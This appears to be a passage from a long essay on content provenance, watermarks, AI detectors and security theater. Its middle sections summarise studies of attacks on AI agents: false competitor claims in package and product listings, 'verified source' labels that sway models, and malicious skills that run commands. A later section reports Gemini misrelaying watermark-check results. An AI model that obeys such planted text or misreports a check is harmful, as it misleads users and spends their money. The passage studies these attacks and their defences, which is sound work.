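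Few experiments have studied Content Credentials. The main one is Feng, Ritchie and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). They built a Twitter-like feed and asked 595 people in the US and the UK to rate how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they believed the claim that came with it. Participants then saw the same feed with provenance information based on the C2PA standard and rated everything again.

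The information helped most with composites, in which someone had combined several images to deceive. People rightly trusted these less when they could see this in the record. For other media, trust moved in both directions, and some non-deceptive items lost credibility. Some deceptive items misled only through a caption, like the Courier's photograph after a reader shared it. A record of edits can't reveal that problem, because nothing in the file itself is deceptive.

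Feng and colleagues also showed participants some provenance records marked incomplete or invalid. Participants trusted and believed media with these records less, and in some cases stopped believing honest media. A record can fail because a certificate has expired, even though the picture hasn't changed, as with C2PA's Arizona election image. The researchers conclude that users confuse the credibility of the provenance record with that of the picture. Two of the five researchers work at Adobe, which promotes Content Credentials, so they had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

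Their experiment supports "invalid taken as false" more firmly than "verified taken as true". The padlock survey is better evidence for the second mistake. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The size of this effect may not carry over to credentials, because they describe a picture rather than a connection.

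A label's name may encourage trust. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten designs for labels on AI-generated images with 911 participants. Participants most trusted the design that used the words "Content Credentials", although none of the labels significantly affected liking, commenting or sharing. People may trust a label without understanding it. The labels told participants that an image was AI-made, so the experiment also doesn't show what people would infer from the same words on a real photograph.

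A much smaller study, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Its 15 participants viewed posts whose creators had credited their use of AI, and 14 reported that they understood the difference between a creator's declaration and an automated flag. Participants often accepted a disclosure without finding the image itself credible. The study can't show how often users of a real platform would judge the two separately, because it had so few participants and they were looking closely at a new display.

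Even a correct statement of origin may have little effect. Adena and colleagues showed one group the photograph of the California protests with a credit line for the agency EPA. In that group, 42.9% said the photograph was AI-generated, compared with 47.2% of people who saw it without the credit. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so most had time to read the line. A credit line isn't a signed record, and people answered from memory after reading the article, but the result suggests that many readers of the Courier would overlook a small note about where its photograph came from.

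Designers have little evidence for choosing a better display. Feng and colleagues varied the wording and appearance of their provenance indicators and found no significant differences. Their participants wanted clearer terms and quicker ways to judge credibility, but a symbol that people can read at a glance leaves little room to explain what a check covers. It might omit, for example, how secure the device that signed the record is. Young and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was still no guidance on how a certificate's security level should affect what viewers see, and that such guidance would be critical for avoiding misplaced trust.

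## How AI agents read signatures and source labels

An AI agent could use the full result of a provenance check, because a program can process much more detail than a badge on a screen can show. But most of the result never reaches the language model that makes the agent's decisions.

### From a check to a prompt

Ordinary code, not the model, computes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate. The agent's developers decide whether their code then rejects the file, adds a phrase such as "signature valid" to the model's prompt, or discards the result and passes on only the content. Unless the code rejects the file, the model receives one long text in which the user's request, any validation result and a stranger's comment look much alike.

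*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, divides an agent's work into three stages. The agent forms beliefs from what it reads, turns them into a plan, and then needs permission from the surrounding software to act. A source label in the prompt can only influence the agent's beliefs, but a check at the permission stage can stop an action regardless of them.

A passed signature check supports the claim "publisher P says s", in the notation of Lampson and colleagues. Once the text is in the prompt, the model may treat the statement s as true. Labeling the text "verified" makes this more likely, even when nobody has verified anything.

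In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" had given a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unaffected. In all five open models, "verified source" overturned the most answers and a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) similarly found that as the stated expertise of the source rose, 11 models followed misleading endorsements more often and became more confident in the wrong answers.

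A model can reasonably give a verified source some weight, but it can't distinguish the word "verified" written by a validator from the same word written by anyone else who can get text into the prompt.

Training a model not to flatter its users may not stop it from agreeing with wrong sources. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra found one pattern of internal activity linked to endorsement by a source and another linked to endorsement by a user. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11 points. They tested answers to questions, not the actions agents take afterwards.

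### Telling the model whom to trust

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how source labels affect the actions an agent chooses. In each of 450 tasks, an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The researchers added a claim to the prompt and labeled it as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source, keeping everything else the same. The prompt also included a policy on which sources could determine the decision.

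Changing the marker changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the claim competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% when the claim supported it. The marker therefore affected the five models' decisions somewhat, but not enough to stop untrusted claims from influencing them. The models made errors in 6.7% of decisions with no added claim, 9.5% with a competing claim marked untrusted and 12.2% with one marked trusted.

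Without the policy, the error rate for untrusted competing claims was 14.9%, so stating the rule removed about a third of those errors. The benefit varied greatly by model. Mistral's rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

Untrusted text can also have an effect that appears only when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user asked for two bags on a flight, but an outdated preference in the prompt was for four. The model Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the user's current request, it chose four, a problem that a test with complete information would have missed. When they deleted the old preference as well, it chose two again.

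The tasks mixed good and bad evidence by design, so these rates don't measure how often deployed agents make mistakes. The source marker was only text in the prompt, so the study did not test agents that receive provenance through a separate channel.

### A false claim from a genuine publisher

In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied what happens when the provenance is entirely correct. A coding agent has to add one package to a project and finds two candidates in a registry. One, connreef, was updated in August 2026 and has 4.21 million downloads a week. The other, poolwarden, was last updated in June 2025 and has 61,000. But poolwarden's description contains a false claim that connreef's development has been frozen and that poolwarden is its maintained successor. The agent installs poolwarden.

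Poolwarden's publisher wrote the sentence in its own listing, under its own account, so it didn't need to break into anything or impersonate anyone. The sentence contains no instruction to the agent, so it isn't a prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for a command).

The researchers built 72 such cases from 24 pairs of packages, varying how strongly the registry data favoured the honest package. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the wrong package in all 72. When the researchers attached a valid provenance signature to the package, the agent chose wrongly in 69 of 72, and the difference could easily be chance. In 36 of those 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature showed who had published poolwarden but was not evidence about connreef.

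To tell the model who was speaking, Louck and colleagues rewrote every description as its publisher's own speech, in the form "monoid-go states…", but the agent still chose wrongly in all 72 cases. In its replies, the agent repeated the attribution and then reasoned as if the claim were established. They also tested stronger measures and recorded how often each one changed the agent's choice between real packages with no planted claim.

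| Change to the description | Wrong choices, out of 72 | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to its publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
| Attributed, with a warning that nobody has checked claims about other packages | 51 | 9.3% |
| False sentence kept inside a note that names the speaker and forbids relying on it | 3 | 2.8% |
| False sentence removed | 0 | 2.6% |
| Whole description removed | 0 | 21.0% |

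The attack still succeeded seven times in ten despite the general warning, which is close to a limit statement for software. The targeted note worked far better, but in one of the three remaining failures, the agent mistook the note for the registry's own warning about the honest package. The note also did harm when the software marked a harmless sentence by mistake, because the visible mark made the whole package look suspicious.

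### Who may make claims about what

Louck and colleagues propose that software check the publisher's standing, meaning its entitlement to make a particular claim about a particular subject. Let s be the speaker, u the subject of the claim, p the property it concerns and v the value it gives. The software admits the claim if

s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p),

and rejects it otherwise. AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the registry has designated to speak about property p. In the example, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is maintenance status and v is "frozen". Poolwarden isn't connreef, and the registry hasn't designated it to report on other packages' maintenance, so the software rejects the claim.

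The rule doesn't use v, so the software doesn't have to determine whether connreef is frozen, which no registry field records. It does have to identify who wrote the description. The registry records this, but agents usually lose that information when they copy the text into a prompt.

The rule is a simple lookup, but the software first has to turn marketing prose into s, u, p and v. Louck and colleagues used a second language model for this, and a separate step to find the sentence to remove. In an early version, the model that found the sentence carried out a task contained in the text it was inspecting. They fixed this by separating the text from the model's instructions.

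The check seldom interferes with honest listings. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs of real listings (0.9%) and added about 13% to the cost of a decision. In a comparison of defences on the same cases, checking standing and then removing the flagged sentence stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked and changed none of the 348 honest choices. AttriGuard, a published defence that looks for text with undue influence on a decision, stopped 7 of the attacks and changed 24 of the honest choices. CaMeL, another published defence, stopped every attack under the strictest policy tested but also refused all 348 honest tasks.

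The rate of flags is more dependable than any single flag. Two different models running the check flagged similar numbers of listings but agreed on only two of the eight that either one flagged. Few publishers are affected, but those who are can lose most of a description. When the software removed text from an honest description, it left only 28% to 42% of it on average.

The researchers wrote the attacks to contain claims about competitors, so it isn't surprising that a check for such claims found them. The check also flagged 89 of 90 attacks from an earlier study. *Standing, Not Truth* attributes these attacks to another group, but they come from a paper by the same three researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

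Across 13 further models, the false claim succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. Larger or newer models were not consistently safer. When the agent had to call an installation tool rather than state a choice, Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 43 of 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

In this wider test, 10.3% of the successful attacks still worked after the sentence was removed. The researchers had predicted that attacks would still work on at most one model, but some worked on seven. The claim did not cause all of these successes, since a few models chose the wrong package even without any description, apparently because they misread the dates.

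Louck and colleagues name two published attacks that checking standing can't stop. ToolHijacker uses a crafted description of the seller's own tool, which the seller is entitled to write. The Criteria Attack inserts a rule for choosing among candidates, which isn't a claim about any of them. An attacker who knew how the check worked could also write insinuations that passed it, but these were so vague that they changed only 1.7% of decisions.

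The check could also suppress a true warning, such as a developer's report that someone else's package has a security hole. The registry can prevent this by adding recognised security teams to AUTHORITY(p) for security advisories, but somebody has to decide which teams qualify.

### Signed purchases

Agents that spend money face the same attack. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires three signed records for a purchase, covering what the user wants, what is in the cart and how to pay. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted claims in product listings, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. One of the Gemini models they tested bought the more expensive product in 73.3% of cases. Every signature check passed because the cart matched the listing.

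AP2's security document tells developers to treat every model as a potential attacker and to have software enforce constraints, such as a price range, that limit the damage. But one of the sample shopping agents leaves the constraints out, and the software counts an empty list as no violations, so the check passes without testing anything.

The researchers' defence compares the cart with the listing the agent saw and prevents the agent from requesting another user's payment details. It blocked two related attacks with no false positives. A false claim about a product creates no mismatch between the two, so for this attack the software can only ask the user to confirm spending that their signed request did not authorise.

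### Skills and the use of provenance to grant trust

Many agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks, often written by strangers. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 11 open-source agents that use skills and found 104 routes by which text in a malicious skill could do harm by reaching a sensitive operation, such as running a command or disclosing a file. In one case the user asked the agent only to use a skill and follow its instructions, and the agent ran a command that the skill's author had written into an input field.

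No agent could distinguish a tool argument that came from a skill from one that came from the user. The few agents that used a skill's provenance at all used it "to grant, not to deny":

- OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without asking the user.
- Qwen Code reads a list of permitted tools from the skill's own file and approves those tools automatically.
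- Pochi classifies loading a skill as a read-only action, which needs no approval.

In Qwen Code, the author of a skill can therefore choose which of the user's safeguards to switch off.

The main test used permissive settings. Under the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 routes the researchers could retest still worked, because some operations ran without being checked against the approval rules and the rules didn't cover others.

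A model also seems more likely to follow instructions when they come from an installed skill. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked when the researchers pasted the same instructions into an ordinary message. Some of that drop may be chance, because agents' behaviour varies between runs and the researchers had selected the 104 for succeeding the first time. But several agents tell the model to follow installed skills, which would also produce a drop. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the number of working attacks may differ for other models.

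*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes the opposite default, in which a skill remains untrusted until somebody verifies its behaviour, even if it has a valid signature. The operator sets one of four levels before the agent starts, and this level determines when software must ask a person to approve an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

| Level | Evidence about the skill | Irreversible actions |
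|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None, or only a signature | A person approves each one |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined it and vouches that it does only what it lists | Software approves the listed ones |
| Tested | It has also passed tests with agents that try to cause damage | As above, and software compares the log with what changed |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof covers its behaviour | As for "tested" |

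Metere argues that people who must approve everything soon approve without reading, so verification is needed to reduce the number of approval requests. The "declared" level still relies on a signer's word, but the signer vouches for the skill's behaviour, and the operator has authorised that signer in advance to do so.

The comparison with the log detected every fault that Metere planted in simulated runs, but it checks only the type of operation and its target. If the Courier's agent had permission to update the flood page and wrote the wrong water level there, the comparison would not detect the error.

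A certificate for one property doesn't certify another. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) reports no relation between a security scanner's risk scores for 232 skills and how much those skills helped agents with their tasks. The scanner rated eight skills unsafe to install, but closer reading by language models confirmed a real concern in only one, which told the agent to guess passwords and install its own access key. The paper recommends that a certificate list the scan as a separate field, with the tool's version and rules, so that nobody takes "helpful" to mean "safe".

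### What a machine-readable guarantee has to carry

These failures suggest that software needs a fuller record than the single word "valid". For the Courier's photograph of the dam, that record might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the photograph |
|---|---|
| Data covered | The image and its signed record, but not the comment a reader added |
| Speaker | The Courier, identified by a certificate from a named issuer |
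| Statement | A camera captured this image at the Arden dam on Tuesday morning |
| Checks | Signature passed; revocation not checked |
| Standing | The Courier may speak about where and when its staff took pictures, but not about the condition of the dam |
| Permitted use | Showing the picture with a credit, but not issuing an evacuation alert |

The signer can supply the statement, and the validator can fill in the other fields except standing and permitted use, which must come from the relying party or a platform it trusts. If signers could fill in those two, any publisher could grant itself authority, as skill authors can in Qwen Code. Software must also refuse or ask when a field is empty. Otherwise a missing constraint can count as a passed check, as it does in AP2's sample agent.

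The experiments with source markers and attributed descriptions show that giving this record to the model as text would help only sometimes. Code outside the model has to compare the proposed action with the record and block the action if it doesn't fit. For example, an alert system could require a statement from the dam's operator about the dam's condition, and nothing in a reader's comment could change that requirement.

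Enforcement can only be as good as the record it relies on. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a browser that gives a credential to each script offering tools to an agent, and lets only the holder of a tool's credential replace or withdraw that tool. This stopped every attack that tried to replace or withdraw another script's tools, all of which had succeeded before. But the credential proves "continuous possession, not identity", so a malicious advertising script on the same page can register its own tool and get an equally valid credential. The researchers therefore added a second model, which cannot use tools, to read suspicious content first.

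Code can also control what an agent does much more easily than what it writes. The agent in the neighbourhood group only wrote a false summary and never tried to issue an alert. To stop that summary, software would have to extract the claim about the dam from the agent's prose and check whether the Courier had standing to make it. The extraction would again depend on a language model.

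## Overstated claims and security theater

People and AI agents can read too much into "verified" on their own, but companies that promote a check sometimes encourage them to. The extreme case is security theater, a measure that makes people feel more secure without making them safer. Bruce Schneier, who co-designed the log with constantly changing keys, introduced the term in *Beyond Fear* (2003). His essay *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives the example of guards who check photo IDs in office lobbies. The check looks like security, but an attacker can carry an ID too.

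Schneier thinks security theater is sometimes worthwhile. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes a hospital where newborns wore electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if anyone carried a baby out of the ward. The US had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years and about four million births a year, so each baby's risk was roughly 1 in 375,000. Schneier concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to calm parents while staff took the baby away for tests, and that this was worth the small cost. He makes a similar case for the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies adopted in the 1980s after the Tylenol poisonings. A poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal, but random poisonings were so rare that the seals brought public fear closer to the real danger.

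This defence works only when fear exceeds the risk. Schneier warns that too much security theater makes people feel safer than they are, and that companies and politicians can use it to avoid the work of real protection. His examples also involve measures that lead few people to take risks. Parents don't leave a baby unattended because it has a bracelet, but a reader may well decide whether to leave home because of a badge on a particular photograph.

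### A test for theater

Feelings are hard to measure, but companies' descriptions of their products are on record, so a practical test for security theater is to compare what a company claims a measure does with what it does against a named adversary. The adversary has to be named because almost every measure stops someone. For example, a website can correctly describe the hash beside a download as protection against accidental damage, but presenting it as protection against an intruder who controls the server is security theater.

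Many cases fall between these two, because the measure hinders the adversary but less than its promoters claim. Such claims are overstated, and the remedy may be to change the description and keep the measure. The test doesn't depend on motive, since a company can sincerely believe in a product that doesn't work.

### Seals on websites

Online shops have long displayed seals from certification companies to reassure customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with these seals were safer. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and gave them email addresses to see whether spam followed. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

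Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a famous one that customers already trust, so unless the issuer screens applicants strictly, dubious sites will be overrepresented among its customers. The figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. Most certified sites were still harmless, but a customer who preferred sites with the seal slightly increased their risk.

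TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned a site's privacy policy, and a site can publish an accurate policy and still send spam. So the seal could be correct by its own rules while customers read it as a general recommendation. Seals can avoid this problem. Edelman found that a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, certified sites that were somewhat more trustworthy than average.

ControlScan sold websites seals with wording such as "Verified Secure" and "Privacy Protected". In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had done little or nothing to verify many of the sites' protections. The seals also displayed the current date, although nobody checked the sites daily. ControlScan settled, and its founder gave up $102,000. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a similar FTC case for $200,000. It had told the public that it recertified every site annually, but according to the FTC it failed to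 do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

A "Verified Secure" seal would have been useful to a thief who wanted customers' card numbers, and the thief would not have had to pass an inspection to get one. By the test above, the seal was security theater. TRUSTe's seal is a less clear case, because the company did examine sites when they first applied.

### Accuracy claims for detectors

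The FTC applied the same law to AI detection in 2025. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is close to chance. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to notify customers.

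The 98% figure may have been reasonable for some set of academic papers, but it was misleading because customers used the tool on other kinds of text. The FTC did not have to show that AI detection is impossible.

Image detectors, which look for traces of AI generation and don't need a planted watermark, have the same weakness. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They used AI to make two altered versions of each of 15 real images related to the 2026 war with Iran. One version had improved lighting and a blurred background, while the other changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike.

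| Tool | Real images called AI | Touched-up images called AI | Heavily altered images called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result as nine images but also as 73.33%, which would be eleven.)

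ScamAI reports a general detection accuracy of 95.3% on its website. If that rate applied to these photographs, the chance of six or more errors in 15 would be about 1 in 27,000. The figure may be correct for the company's own test set, and ScamAI also warns on the site that accuracy varies by type of media. But a person with a blurry picture from a war zone needs to know the error rate for pictures of that kind. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that such pictures often have the blur, high contrast and unusual lighting that cause errors in his tool.

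The two tools that never flagged a real photograph missed the most heavily altered ones. A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off. It also hides differences in what the tools count as "AI-generated", since individual tools flagged from 27% to 93% of the touched-up photographs. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool's result differed from the others'.

### Promotion of credentials and watermarks

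Golaszewski and colleagues write that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the standard delivers. They cite a three-minute Adobe video from 2025. They worry that policymakers and the public will trust the credentials more than they should, and they want C2PA's public communications to clarify the standard's limits.

Several of the claims covered earlier can be tested. The white paper's promise that any change to a file will invalidate its record is false, because someone can edit only the parts the hash doesn't cover. Nikon's statement that its service "increases the credibility of images" is harder to test, because credibility is how believable people find a picture, and the statement could be true even of a camera that signs forgeries.

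Content Credentials are still not security theater, because they reveal when someone without the signing key has changed the covered part of a file. The problem is that the promotion overstates what they prove, despite C2PA's own disclaimer that they do not establish whether content is true.

Meta said its detector would recognise Content Seal, the invisible watermark in pictures from its Muse Image model, even after cropping, compression or a screenshot. The News International's *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (2026) describes a Reuters test of this claim in July. The detector recognised all 40 pictures that Reuters generated, but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 70%.

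Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that the signal "may be lost if an image is heavily cropped", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. That is a fair technical limit, and other companies' marks have limits too, but the original promise did not mention it. Someone can defeat the mark without meaning to, just by cropping a picture to fit a post.

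### Real pictures with an AI label

In 2024 Meta began to label posts "Made with AI" when a picture's metadata contained a standard sign of AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, got it on a picture of a basketball game and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. The metadata indicated only that somebody had used an AI feature on the file, perhaps for minor retouching, but Meta's label turned this into a claim about how the picture was made. Vasani's report for The Verge, *Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as ‘Made by AI’*, made the claim stronger still by quoting the label as "Made by AI".

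Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024 and let users click on it for an explanation. For pictures that people had only edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu that September. Meta accuses fewer photographers with the new wording, but readers learn almost nothing from it without clicking.

The error had larger consequences in the Iran war. After false rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Users ran the video through Hive, which labelled it "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9%. They posted the result alongside the video, and some claimed it proved Netanyahu was dead.

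Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other images of the same café confirmed the video was authentic. They think a filter or a light edit blurred the background and triggered the detector, though Hive did not answer their questions. People inferred from the tool's score that AI had invented the whole scene, and then that the prime minister was dead. The second inference would have been wrong even if the detector had been right, because a living politician's staff can also publish a fake video. Hive was one of the two tools that correctly identified all 15 real photographs in the audit, so a user who had checked its record would have had some reason to trust it.

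A correct result can mislead in the same way. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes a sharp picture of an American pilot kneeling before a local man in Kuwait after parachuting from his jet. The picture contained Google's SynthID watermark, and the pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand. But a video showed the same scene, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and AFP found an earlier, blurry version that detection tools classified as real. Somebody had apparently used AI to sharpen a real photograph. Anyone who checked only the watermark could have concluded that the encounter never happened.

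In other cases, the watermark was a warning people needed. AFP also found SynthID in a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. The fire was real, but the flames and smoke were far smaller in the original picture. In January, an AI-enhanced frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis led some people to mistake the phone in his hand for a weapon. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found SynthID in that picture too. The watermark result was the same for the pictures of the pilot, the fire and the phone, and investigators had to find the originals to tell what the AI had changed.

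### A chatbot between the detector and the user

For much of 2026, Google told people who wanted to check for SynthID to ask its chatbot, Gemini. They therefore received Gemini's description of the detector's result instead of the result itself.

The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how Gemini gave the outlet's journalists three different answers about the same picture. In January the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the crying version, and the journalists published this result. When they repeated the check, Gemini's answer did not mention SynthID and described the picture as "an authentic photograph". On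 a third attempt, Gemini reported that according to SynthID the picture was not made with Google's AI, but that it could not rule out other tools.

The second answer was wrong, since the White House did not dispute that the picture was altered. The third could be true if someone had used another company's tool, but it contradicts the first. Google said it could not reproduce the first answer, and outsiders had no other easy way to check. The Intercept itself described SynthID as "proving whether a piece of online content is authentic", which no watermark can do.

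*Warning* (Schenk, July 2026) describes a reproducible fault in Gemini's watermark checks. Schenk, who works for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, made a picture and a video with Gemini, took a real photograph and a real video, and uploaded them in pairs in four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. It reported a watermark in the real photograph when the AI picture came first, and reported none in the AI picture when the real photograph came first. An on-screen message indicated each time that Gemini was contacting the detection tool, so the user had good reason to think it had run a new check.

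Google announced a fix on 16 July, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm it. The fault doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's results, because Gemini had given different answers about files in the same message. Schenk suspected that the detector's results got mixed up as they passed through the chatbot. If so, users could not have judged the reliability of the answers they read from the detector's published accuracy.

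On 7 October Google opened a separate website for the detector. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to "easily identify" content created with Google's or its partners' AI tools. The website lets people use the detector without a chatbot, but "made or edited", the wording on the five politicians' pictures that Full Fact reported on two weeks later, is still ambiguous.

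### Whether marks reach readers

A mark can't help readers if publishers or platforms remove it or don't display it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find out. The same month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled only 30% of its AI-generated test posts.

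News publishers rarely attach credentials that readers can check. IPTC, the news media standards body, runs a monthly survey called Metawatch that examines the main picture in up to 20 recent articles from each publisher. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that in the results for 1 July, 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%) had a credential. Thirteen of these were valid, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate.

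OpenAI had signed six of the 15, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. IPTC had signed the other four, which came from its own website. No camera maker or newspaper had signed any of them, so the sample contained no photograph like the Courier's, with a credential that the newspaper had signed itself.

By 1 November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 pictures, or about 40, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). IPTC also found no older kinds of metadata, such as the photographer's name or a copyright notice, in the pictures of 377 out of 477 publishers.

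IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares this with a 2018 IMATAG survey, in which 80% of news pictures had no embedded metadata. In September 2026 the figure was 89.3%, even though IPTC samples only main pictures, which are the most likely to keep their credits. Over four monthly runs, 18 publishers went from some metadata to none, and nine went the other way. Publishers can improve, as USA Today did by going from 0% of pictures with credits in 2019 to 95%. IPTC warns that it is hard to tell whether a publisher never embedded the data or an image delivery service stripped it; in either case, the reader gets a picture without it.

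### The case for partial measures

Defenders of these marks argue that the marks can be useful without stopping experts. In July 2026 a picture circulated that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found a SynthID mark in it, and The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark had survived a screenshot. McConnell had been in hospital in June and had rarely appeared in public since, so the picture was plausible and a quick answer was valuable.

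The maker of that picture used a generator that adds a watermark and did not remove it. Many people who make fakes for amusement or attention will do the same, because removal takes some effort and they have little at stake. Watermarks are worth keeping because they work against these people, even though they are weak against skilled attackers. They become misleading when someone takes "no watermark found" to mean that a picture is genuine, because skilled attackers' pictures will pass the check.

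Schneier's defence of reassurance could also apply here. Many people in the British experiment mistook a real news agency photograph for an AI picture. If readers fear fakes in established newspapers more than they should, a badge on the Courier's own website may bring their fear closer to the actual risk. The same badge on a stranger's picture could give false confidence. As Edelman found with website seals, those with the most to gain from a badge may be the least trustworthy, and a forger needs only one camera that signs images it shouldn't. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion article in Time, Ziv (2026) warns of such false confidence in content marked as genuine.

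The remaining argument is that adoption has to start somewhere. Website encryption also spread gradually, and it could not have spread if every site had waited for the others. A few broadcasters have started using credentials. IPTC reports that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year.

A missing credential is much stronger evidence that a picture is fake when most honest publishers use credentials. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a feed are fake and, generously, that no forger can obtain a valid credential. If 0.54% of the honest pictures have one, a picture without a credential has a 10.05% chance of being fake, barely above the original 10%. If 90% of the honest pictures have one, the chance rises to about 53%. The argument for starting early therefore gives publishers a good reason to begin signing, but promoters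 can't yet offer readers the benefits of near-universal use. At November's rate, a reader who distrusted every picture without a credential would distrust more than 99% of the pictures that news publishers run.

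## What a limit statement should contain

A company should state a check's limits specifically enough for a relying party to act on them. "No method is perfect" is too general because it is true of every check. A complete limit statement has seven parts.

1. **The exact claim.** The wording should be no broader than the guarantee. "An AI tool processed this file" is also true of a retouched photograph, but "AI made this picture" is not.
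2. **Who vouches for it.** Readers can decide how far they trust the Courier, but not how far they trust the word "verified".
3. **Assumptions and adversary.** Nikon's credentials assumed that the camera would sign only its own pictures, and nobody told the people relying on them.
4. **Error rates, with test conditions.** An accuracy figure from academic papers misleads someone who is checking a blog post.
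5. **What the check does not cover.** This includes captions, comments and any part of the file outside the hash.
6. **What a failed or missing result means.** Otherwise people may take an expired certificate for a forgery.
7. **The date and version.** A signature that passed in August may fail in September because the issuer has revoked the certificate.

### How other fields state limits

Cryptographers define security in terms of an attacker. The standard test for signatures, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest described in 1988, is a game. The attacker has the public key and can choose any messages for the signer to sign. To win, the attacker must then produce a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

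Whether a signature can be forged depends on the attacker's powers. In the simplest version of the RSA scheme, the signature on a number m is m^d mod n, where d is secret. Nobody knows a practical way to sign a given number with only the public key. But an attacker who gets signatures on 2 and 3 can multiply them mod n to get a valid signature on 6, because 2^d × 3^d = 6^d. Practical schemes prevent this by hashing and padding the message before signing it.

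Under this definition, Horshack's trick with the Nikon camera isn't a forgery, because the attacker is allowed to choose what the signer signs. A camera credential needs a separate guarantee that the camera signs only what its sensor captured, which a secure signature scheme can't provide.

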